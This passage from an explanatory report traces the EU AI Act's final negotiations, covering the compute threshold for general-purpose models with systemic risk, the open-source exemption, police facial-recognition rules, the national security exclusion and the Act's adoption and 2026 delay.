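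On 26 February 2024, after the ambassadors had approved the final text, Microsoft announced a partnership in which it would invest €15 million in Mistral and Mistral would offer its models through Microsoft's cloud service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the Act, said the talk of European champions looked like a front for American lobbying. The Commission said it would examine the agreement. The partnership made the case for European independence look weaker, but it does not show that Microsoft was behind the French position. Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules and had raised far more money from other investors.

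### The compromise and the number

The Commission drafted a compromise after the paper appeared, and the Spanish Presidency sent a version to the ambassadors on 28 November. This version replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models" and kept the duties in the law, but let companies show compliance by following a code of practice. The three governments had wanted the code to replace those duties.

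In this version, as the Council of the EU set it out, a model would fall into the stricter "systemic risk" tier if its training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU would also qualify. The Commission could change both figures by implementing act.

Eight days later, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, a leaked draft of 6 December, set the threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and removed the presumption based on business users from the article. The negotiators also switched to delegated acts, which the Parliament can veto, for changing the threshold. Perhaps in exchange, they reduced the obligations in the lower tier. The November text had required every developer to evaluate its model, but the December text required this only for models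 with systemic risk. The negotiators settled the rules on models in the early hours of 7 December and spent the rest of the session mainly on policing.

No known public document explains why the negotiators chose 10^25. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December deal, they debated figures from 10^21 to 10^26. A prominent paper on frontier AI had offered 10^26 as an example threshold in July 2023, and the US executive order on AI of 30 October used it to decide which developers had to report to the government. The final Act's recitals explain why compute can approximate a model's capabilities, but not why the threshold is 10^25. After the deal, the Commission said that the threshold captured GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says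 only that legislators "likely" meant to capture the most advanced models of the time.

The drafts suggest a reason for the lower threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025, so a threshold of 10^26 would have covered no known model in December 2023. This mattered less while widely used models could qualify through their business users. Once the negotiators removed that route, they needed a lower threshold for the stricter tier to cover any known models.

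### Which models are above the line

Developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The factor is 6 because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to learn from the error.

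Meta's Llama 3 models fall on both sides of the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter version was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. The 405-billion-parameter version was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The table adds other models, with figures for GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3 calculated using the same formula and Epoch AI's estimates for the rest.

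| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Mistral Large (2024) | 1.1 × 10^25 | Barely | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

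The argument began with GPT-3, which is far below the 10^25 threshold. Mistral Large, which Mistral released on the day of the Microsoft deal, may be just above it, although Epoch AI rates its estimate of the model's training compute as imprecise.

### Is compute a sensible test?

Critics soon said the threshold was too low. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calculated in March 2024 that a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $10 million and one of 10^26 about $100 million. He pointed out that many companies had already spent the smaller sum and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more models than it expected. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25, and another 22 that it could not rule out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028.

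Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. They thought a compute threshold works best when it captures only the ten to twenty most advanced models, and that the current one includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk. But raising it would help only briefly. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, roughly as many as it counted above 10^25 in mid-2025. Erben and colleagues therefore wanted a review twice a year.

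The opposite complaint is that the test misses efficient models. The Chinese company DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V3 to use only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. Trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the model used about a third of the threshold's compute, yet it competed with larger models. Developers can also improve a finished model with little extra compute by training it further, or let it compute for longer when it answers. In Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* (2025), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier acknowledged that many models were probably above the threshold and that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. Raising the threshold would cover fewer models but miss more of the efficient ones.

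A deeper objection is that compute does not measure risk. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and systemic risks as risks specific to such capabilities. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* calls these definitions tautological. Most of the dangers that OpenAI listed for GPT-4, including disinformation and bias, had already appeared in smaller models, so it is unclear which dangers are specific to advanced models. Erben and colleagues agree that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk is "poorly understood".

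The legislators partly addressed all of this. A company whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the company must supply the evidence and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria include the model's number of users and the quality of its training data. For models that run AI agents, the Commission has said that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive. The Commission can also amend the threshold and add benchmarks.

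These provisions make the threshold defensible as a first filter. Compute has a practical advantage over capability tests because a developer can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can check it against the hardware used. But the regulator has to keep the threshold up to date. Designating a model below it also depends on officials noticing that the model is capable and having the staff to assess it, and the company has little reason to alert them.

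### The two levels of duties

Under the final Act, the provider of any general-purpose model must write technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also meet the two copyright duties. The provider of a model with systemic risk must in addition:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will;
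- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

For most developers, this is much less than the Parliament wanted. Unlike Article 28b, the final Act requires risk management only in the upper tier and has no general duty to use only vetted data. The firm with the CV-ranking tool will learn more about the model it buys than it would have under the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the developer does not have to correct the model's biases first.

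France, Germany and Italy also got a delay in sanctions. They had wanted sanctions to apply only after repeated breaches, but the legislators instead set a date after which a first breach can be enough. The duties for models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers only started on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

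### The open-source exemption

Article 28b made no exception for developers that publish their models free of charge. In July 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future published a joint paper asking legislators to ensure that sharing AI components in a public repository would not trigger the Act's duties, and to set requirements for foundation models that small and non-commercial developers could meet. The organisations argued that open models let outside researchers find faults and let small companies build products without depending on a few large suppliers.

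Some AI safety researchers opposed a broad exemption. A developer that offers a model over the internet can block abusive users or withdraw the model. Once it has published the model's weights (the parameters learned in training), it can do neither, and users can remove the safeguards. This argument is strongest for the most capable models and does not justify much paperwork for small ones.

In its note of 28 November, the Spanish Presidency asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for open models without systemic risk. The draft of 6 December contained two versions of the exemption. Under the final Act, providers of such models need not write the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies, provided that the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model and that the weights, architecture and usage information are public.

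| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream companies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The copyright duties remain because no one can tell from published weights which texts a developer used. For the same reason, the exemption leaves downstream companies without some information about training. The CV-ranking firm can freely test and alter an open model it builds on, but it may know less about how that model was trained than a customer of a closed model would.

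The exemption suited Mistral, which had published its first model under an open licence in September 2023. It helps Meta less, because Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold and every duty therefore applies to it. Meta's licence also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's condition that anyone may use the model. A recital excludes from the exemption any components that a developer charges for or otherwise monetises.

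## How were facial recognition and policing settled, and how did the deal become law?

After agreeing on general-purpose models on 7 December 2023, the negotiators still had to decide how police could use AI. The hardest question was remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces, or another feature such as gait, with a database. Police can do this live, for example by checking everyone who crosses a square, or later, by searching recordings.

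### Live facial recognition

The Commission's 2021 proposal banned live identification only when the police used it in places open to the public. Companies could still sell the systems, and the police could still use them for three purposes:

- to search for specific victims of crime, including missing children;
- to prevent an imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a terrorist attack;
- to find suspects in 32 categories of crime, taken from the rules on the European Arrest Warrant, if the maximum sentence was at least three years.

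Each government would decide whether to allow any of this. A court or an independent authority would have to approve each use, though in urgent cases approval could come afterwards. *AI Act proposal* (Gross, 2021), a Commission presentation to the Council's working party, justified the stricter treatment of live systems by citing the "constant feeling of surveillance" they create and the limited opportunity to check a match. The ban did not cover the Danish football club Brøndby, which scanned crowds outside its stadium for people it had barred, or police who searched footage after the G20 summit in Hamburg. The Commission classed such systems as high-risk.

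According to European Law Blog's *Pre-Market Requirements, Prior Authorisation and Lex Specialis*, France, Finland, Denmark and the Czech Republic told the Commission in the 2020 consultation that public security justified police use of facial recognition in public places, under strict legal conditions. Policing is also mainly a national responsibility, which helps explain why the Commission let each member state decide whether to allow it.

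Opponents wanted a ban with no exceptions. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, jointly called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public places. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of civil society groups, had been campaigning for the same thing. Its *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* argued that the technology is error-prone and that police do not need to be able to identify everyone all the time.

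The governments' case is strongest for emergencies such as a kidnapping, where a few hours matter, and weaker for a list of crimes that includes fraud and forgery. Prior authorisation only partly answers the critics, because the cameras still have to scan everyone who walks past, even when a judge has decided that the police have good reason to look for one suspect.

The Council widened the exceptions. Slovenia's text of November 2021 let other organisations use live identification on behalf of the police. The civil liberties group Statewatch criticised this change in *Council aims to simplify use of mass biometric surveillance by law enforcement*. The general approach of December 2022 dropped the requirement that a threat to life be imminent and added threats to health and critical infrastructure. It also let governments add other crimes with a maximum sentence of at least five years.

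The Parliament instead deleted all the exceptions and extended the ban to private users such as Brøndby. Under its version, police could search recordings only with a judge's prior approval, and only to investigate a specific serious crime that had already taken place. The centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, tried to restore the Commission's exceptions when the full Parliament voted in June 2023. Members rejected all of its amendments, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*.

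In the final Article 5, the ban again applies only to the police, and the three exceptions return in narrower form. Police may use the technology to look for missing persons and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to respond to an imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or to a genuine present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

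The negotiators haggled over the list of crimes until the end. In its note of 24 November, the Council of the EU cut the Commission's 32 categories to 13. The text it tabled during the final session, which Henning published in *The Member States’ Wish List*, had 19. Governments had added computer crime, environmental crime, armed robbery, arson, sabotage and trafficking in cultural goods. The final list has 16 categories and includes only three of those six additions: environmental crime, armed robbery and sabotage.

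The safeguards also became stricter. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours; the Council's text had allowed 48. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person, and no decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone may be based only on a match. Under Article 5, the police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. They can postpone registration in an emergency, but not the assessment.

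The table applies each version to a suspected murderer and to a suspected fraudster who faces up to four years in prison.

| Version | Live search for the murder suspect | Live search for the fraud suspect | Police searches in recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | With authorisation | With authorisation | High-risk, no authorisation |
| Council, December 2022 | With authorisation | With authorisation | High-risk, no authorisation |
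| Parliament, June 2023 | Banned | Banned | Serious crimes only, with a judge's prior authorisation |
| Final Act, 2024 | With authorisation | Banned | Any crime, with authorisation except for a first identification |

Breton called the result "a full ban…with only three exceptions". The digital rights group Access Now replied in *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* that such a ban was really a guidebook for using the technology. Both descriptions leave out national law. The police may use live identification only in member states that pass a law allowing it, and a state may allow fewer uses than the Act permits.

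### Searches in recordings

The final Act treats recordings more leniently. Under Article 26(10), police who want to search footage for a person suspected or convicted of "a criminal offence" must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation to make an initial identification of a potential suspect if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the crime.

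That exception covers a common use of the technology. European Law Blog describes a 2019 burglary case in Lyon in which French police used facial recognition to identify a suspect, who challenged the system in court without success. Under the Act, police could probably still run such a search without authorisation. They would need authorisation to trace a suspect they had already identified through footage from elsewhere.

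Because the Act treats live and recorded footage differently, a police force might add a short delay to a live system to avoid the rules for live systems. The Act's drafters anticipated this, and the Commission's guidelines confirm that those rules still apply after a minor, artificial delay, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains.

### National security and defence

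The Commission's proposal excluded AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Slovenia added national security to this exclusion, in Article 2(3). The Council of the EU based the addition on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. By December 2022 the Council's exclusion covered military and national security work by any organisation, including private contractors. The Parliament kept the Commission's narrower wording.

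In November 2023, civil society groups objected in ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* that a "blanket exemption" would let authorities avoid the Act's safeguards in policing and border control by invoking national security. An earlier ruling gave their objection some legal support. In a 2020 case about telephone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. The treaty gives governments a good argument for keeping control of their intelligence services, but a weaker one for exempting the companies that sell them software, since the EU routinely sets product rules for companies.

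Spain tried to reach a compromise by splitting the clause in two. In the text Henning published, the Act would not affect governments' powers over national security, but would exclude only systems used exclusively for "military or defence purposes". The Council's summary of the deal, reprinted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement* (2023), makes the same distinction.

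The final Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security. A company that supplies surveillance software only to an intelligence service therefore has no duties under the Act, but the Act applies if the police use the same software to investigate burglaries.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The Parliament wanted to add a requirement that deployers of high-risk systems assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using the systems. Deployers would also have to consult the national authority and representatives of those affected, and allow six weeks for replies.

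The Council's general approach did not require such an assessment. But in its note of 24 November, the Council told governments that some form of assessment was "absolutely necessary" for a deal with the Parliament. Spain offered a "light version" that would apply only to public bodies and to private companies providing services of general interest. They could skip anything that a data protection assessment already covered, and a notification to the authority could replace the consultation.

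Article 27 largely follows the Spanish offer. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city council that buys the CV-ranking tool must describe how and how often it will use the rankings, which applicants this will affect and how it could harm them, who will oversee the tool, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority. A supermarket chain that buys the same tool does not have to do any of this, although its applicants face the same risks.

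### The session of 6 to 8 December 2023

The fifth and final trilogue began at 3 pm on Wednesday 6 December. Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, led the talks for the Council under a mandate that the ambassadors had updated on 29 November and 1 December. Benifei and Tudorache led the Parliament's team, and Breton represented the Commission.

The negotiators discussed the rules for AI models first. After 22 hours they had still not agreed on policing (Baccini, 2023, *22 hours not enough*), and they stopped at 1 pm on Thursday. They resumed at 9 am on Friday and spent much of the day in separate rooms, examining each other's proposals. They finished shortly before midnight, after a total of about 37 hours of talks. The Council and the Parliament dated their announcements 9 December.

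The Parliament's team was divided over the Council's text on policing. According to Henning, who drew on reporting by the news site Euractiv, Tudorache supported the text at least for a time. So did Iratxe García Pérez, the Spanish leader of the Social Democrats in the Parliament, whose party governed Spain and wanted its Presidency to succeed. Benifei opposed it, and the team eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands.

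The Parliament gave up its full ban on live identification and its ban on emotion recognition by police and border guards. It kept bans on emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. It also secured the rights assessment and a limited ban on predictive policing. Police may not use a profile or personality traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, but they may still use software to predict where crimes will happen.

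The Council wanted police to be able to use biometric data to sort people by race, religion or political opinion where those characteristics were directly linked to a specific crime. The final Act bans systems that infer such characteristics from biometric data, with no exception for linked crimes. But it lets police categorise biometric data, and Reclaim Your Face objected that police could still sort people in camera footage by skin colour.

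The Council also won an emergency procedure that lets police deploy a high-risk system before it has passed its conformity assessment. Police register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Agence Europe judged that the Council had the "upper hand" on security, and a comparison with the Parliament's position supports this.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law complained in *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Presidency had pressed the Parliament, after a sleepless night, to accept far-reaching compromises never discussed in preparatory meetings. Policing and national security had been on the trilogue agenda since October, and much of the Council's text closely followed Spain's note of 24 November. But that note did not include the six additional crimes, and the public saw the Council's text only after the deal.

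### From the deal to the Official Journal

The politicians left much of the wording to their staff, and the rule on police searches of recordings changed during the drafting. When the European Parliament announced the deal, it said police would search recordings only for a person convicted or suspected of "a serious crime". The final Act requires only that the person be convicted or suspected of a criminal offence.

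Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who followed the bill for her group, said the change was already in the legal text of 22 December. According to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*, she also said that this text let police search recordings without court approval. The final Act requires authorisation for many searches, but an administrative authority can give it instead of a court. She was right that the law does not match the announced deal on the seriousness of the crime. Reclaim Your Face blamed pressure from governments, above all France, which was preparing for the Paris Olympics.

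Belgium took over the Presidency in January 2024 and sent governments the consolidated text on Sunday 21 January. The next day, the Euractiv journalist Luca Bertuzzi published the 892-page document, and Laura Caroli, an adviser in the Parliament, followed with a cleaner version of 258 pages. In IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*, Bertuzzi said he published the text because of the "massive public attention" to the law.

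The ambassadors in Coreper were due to vote on 2 February. According to Irish Legal News' *Text of EU’s historic AI Act leaked*, France pushed for a delay, and Germany and Austria also had reservations. Kirsten Rulf, who had negotiated on AI for the German chancellery, told Tech Monitor that the schedule was "incredibly tight", particularly for a country like Germany, where each ministry is responsible for its own field. Germany announced its support on 30 January, and France dropped its opposition just before the vote. The ambassadors then approved the text unanimously.

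| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Coreper approves the text |
| 13 February | The Parliament's two lead committees approve it by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions |
| 13 March | The full Parliament adopts it by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions |
| April | The Parliament approves a corrigendum |
| 21 May | The Council adopts the Act |
| 13 June | The presidents of the Parliament and the Council sign it |
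| 12 July | The Official Journal publishes it |
| 1 August | It enters into force |

The corrigendum was needed because the Parliament voted before the EU's lawyer-linguists had finished checking the text in every official language. It corrected the drafting without renegotiating the political agreement, and the Council adopted the corrected version.

### Later verdicts and the 2026 amendment

Some of the people who wrote the Act soon criticized it. Zenner told the Financial Times in July 2024 that time pressure had left many things open. Mazzini, who left the Commission that year, said that the legislators had perhaps set the bar too high and that the Act might give companies too little legal certainty to go ahead with their products. Benifei had defended the outcome on the night of the deal, telling Agence Europe that "the effort was worth it" because the law put rights and freedoms at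 the centre of AI development, and adding that implementation would be essential.

The Act's duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU agreed to a delay in their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

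The ban on live identification has applied since 2 February 2025, and the amendment did not postpone it. But the authorisation rule for recordings is one of the high-risk duties, so police do not have to follow it until December 2027.
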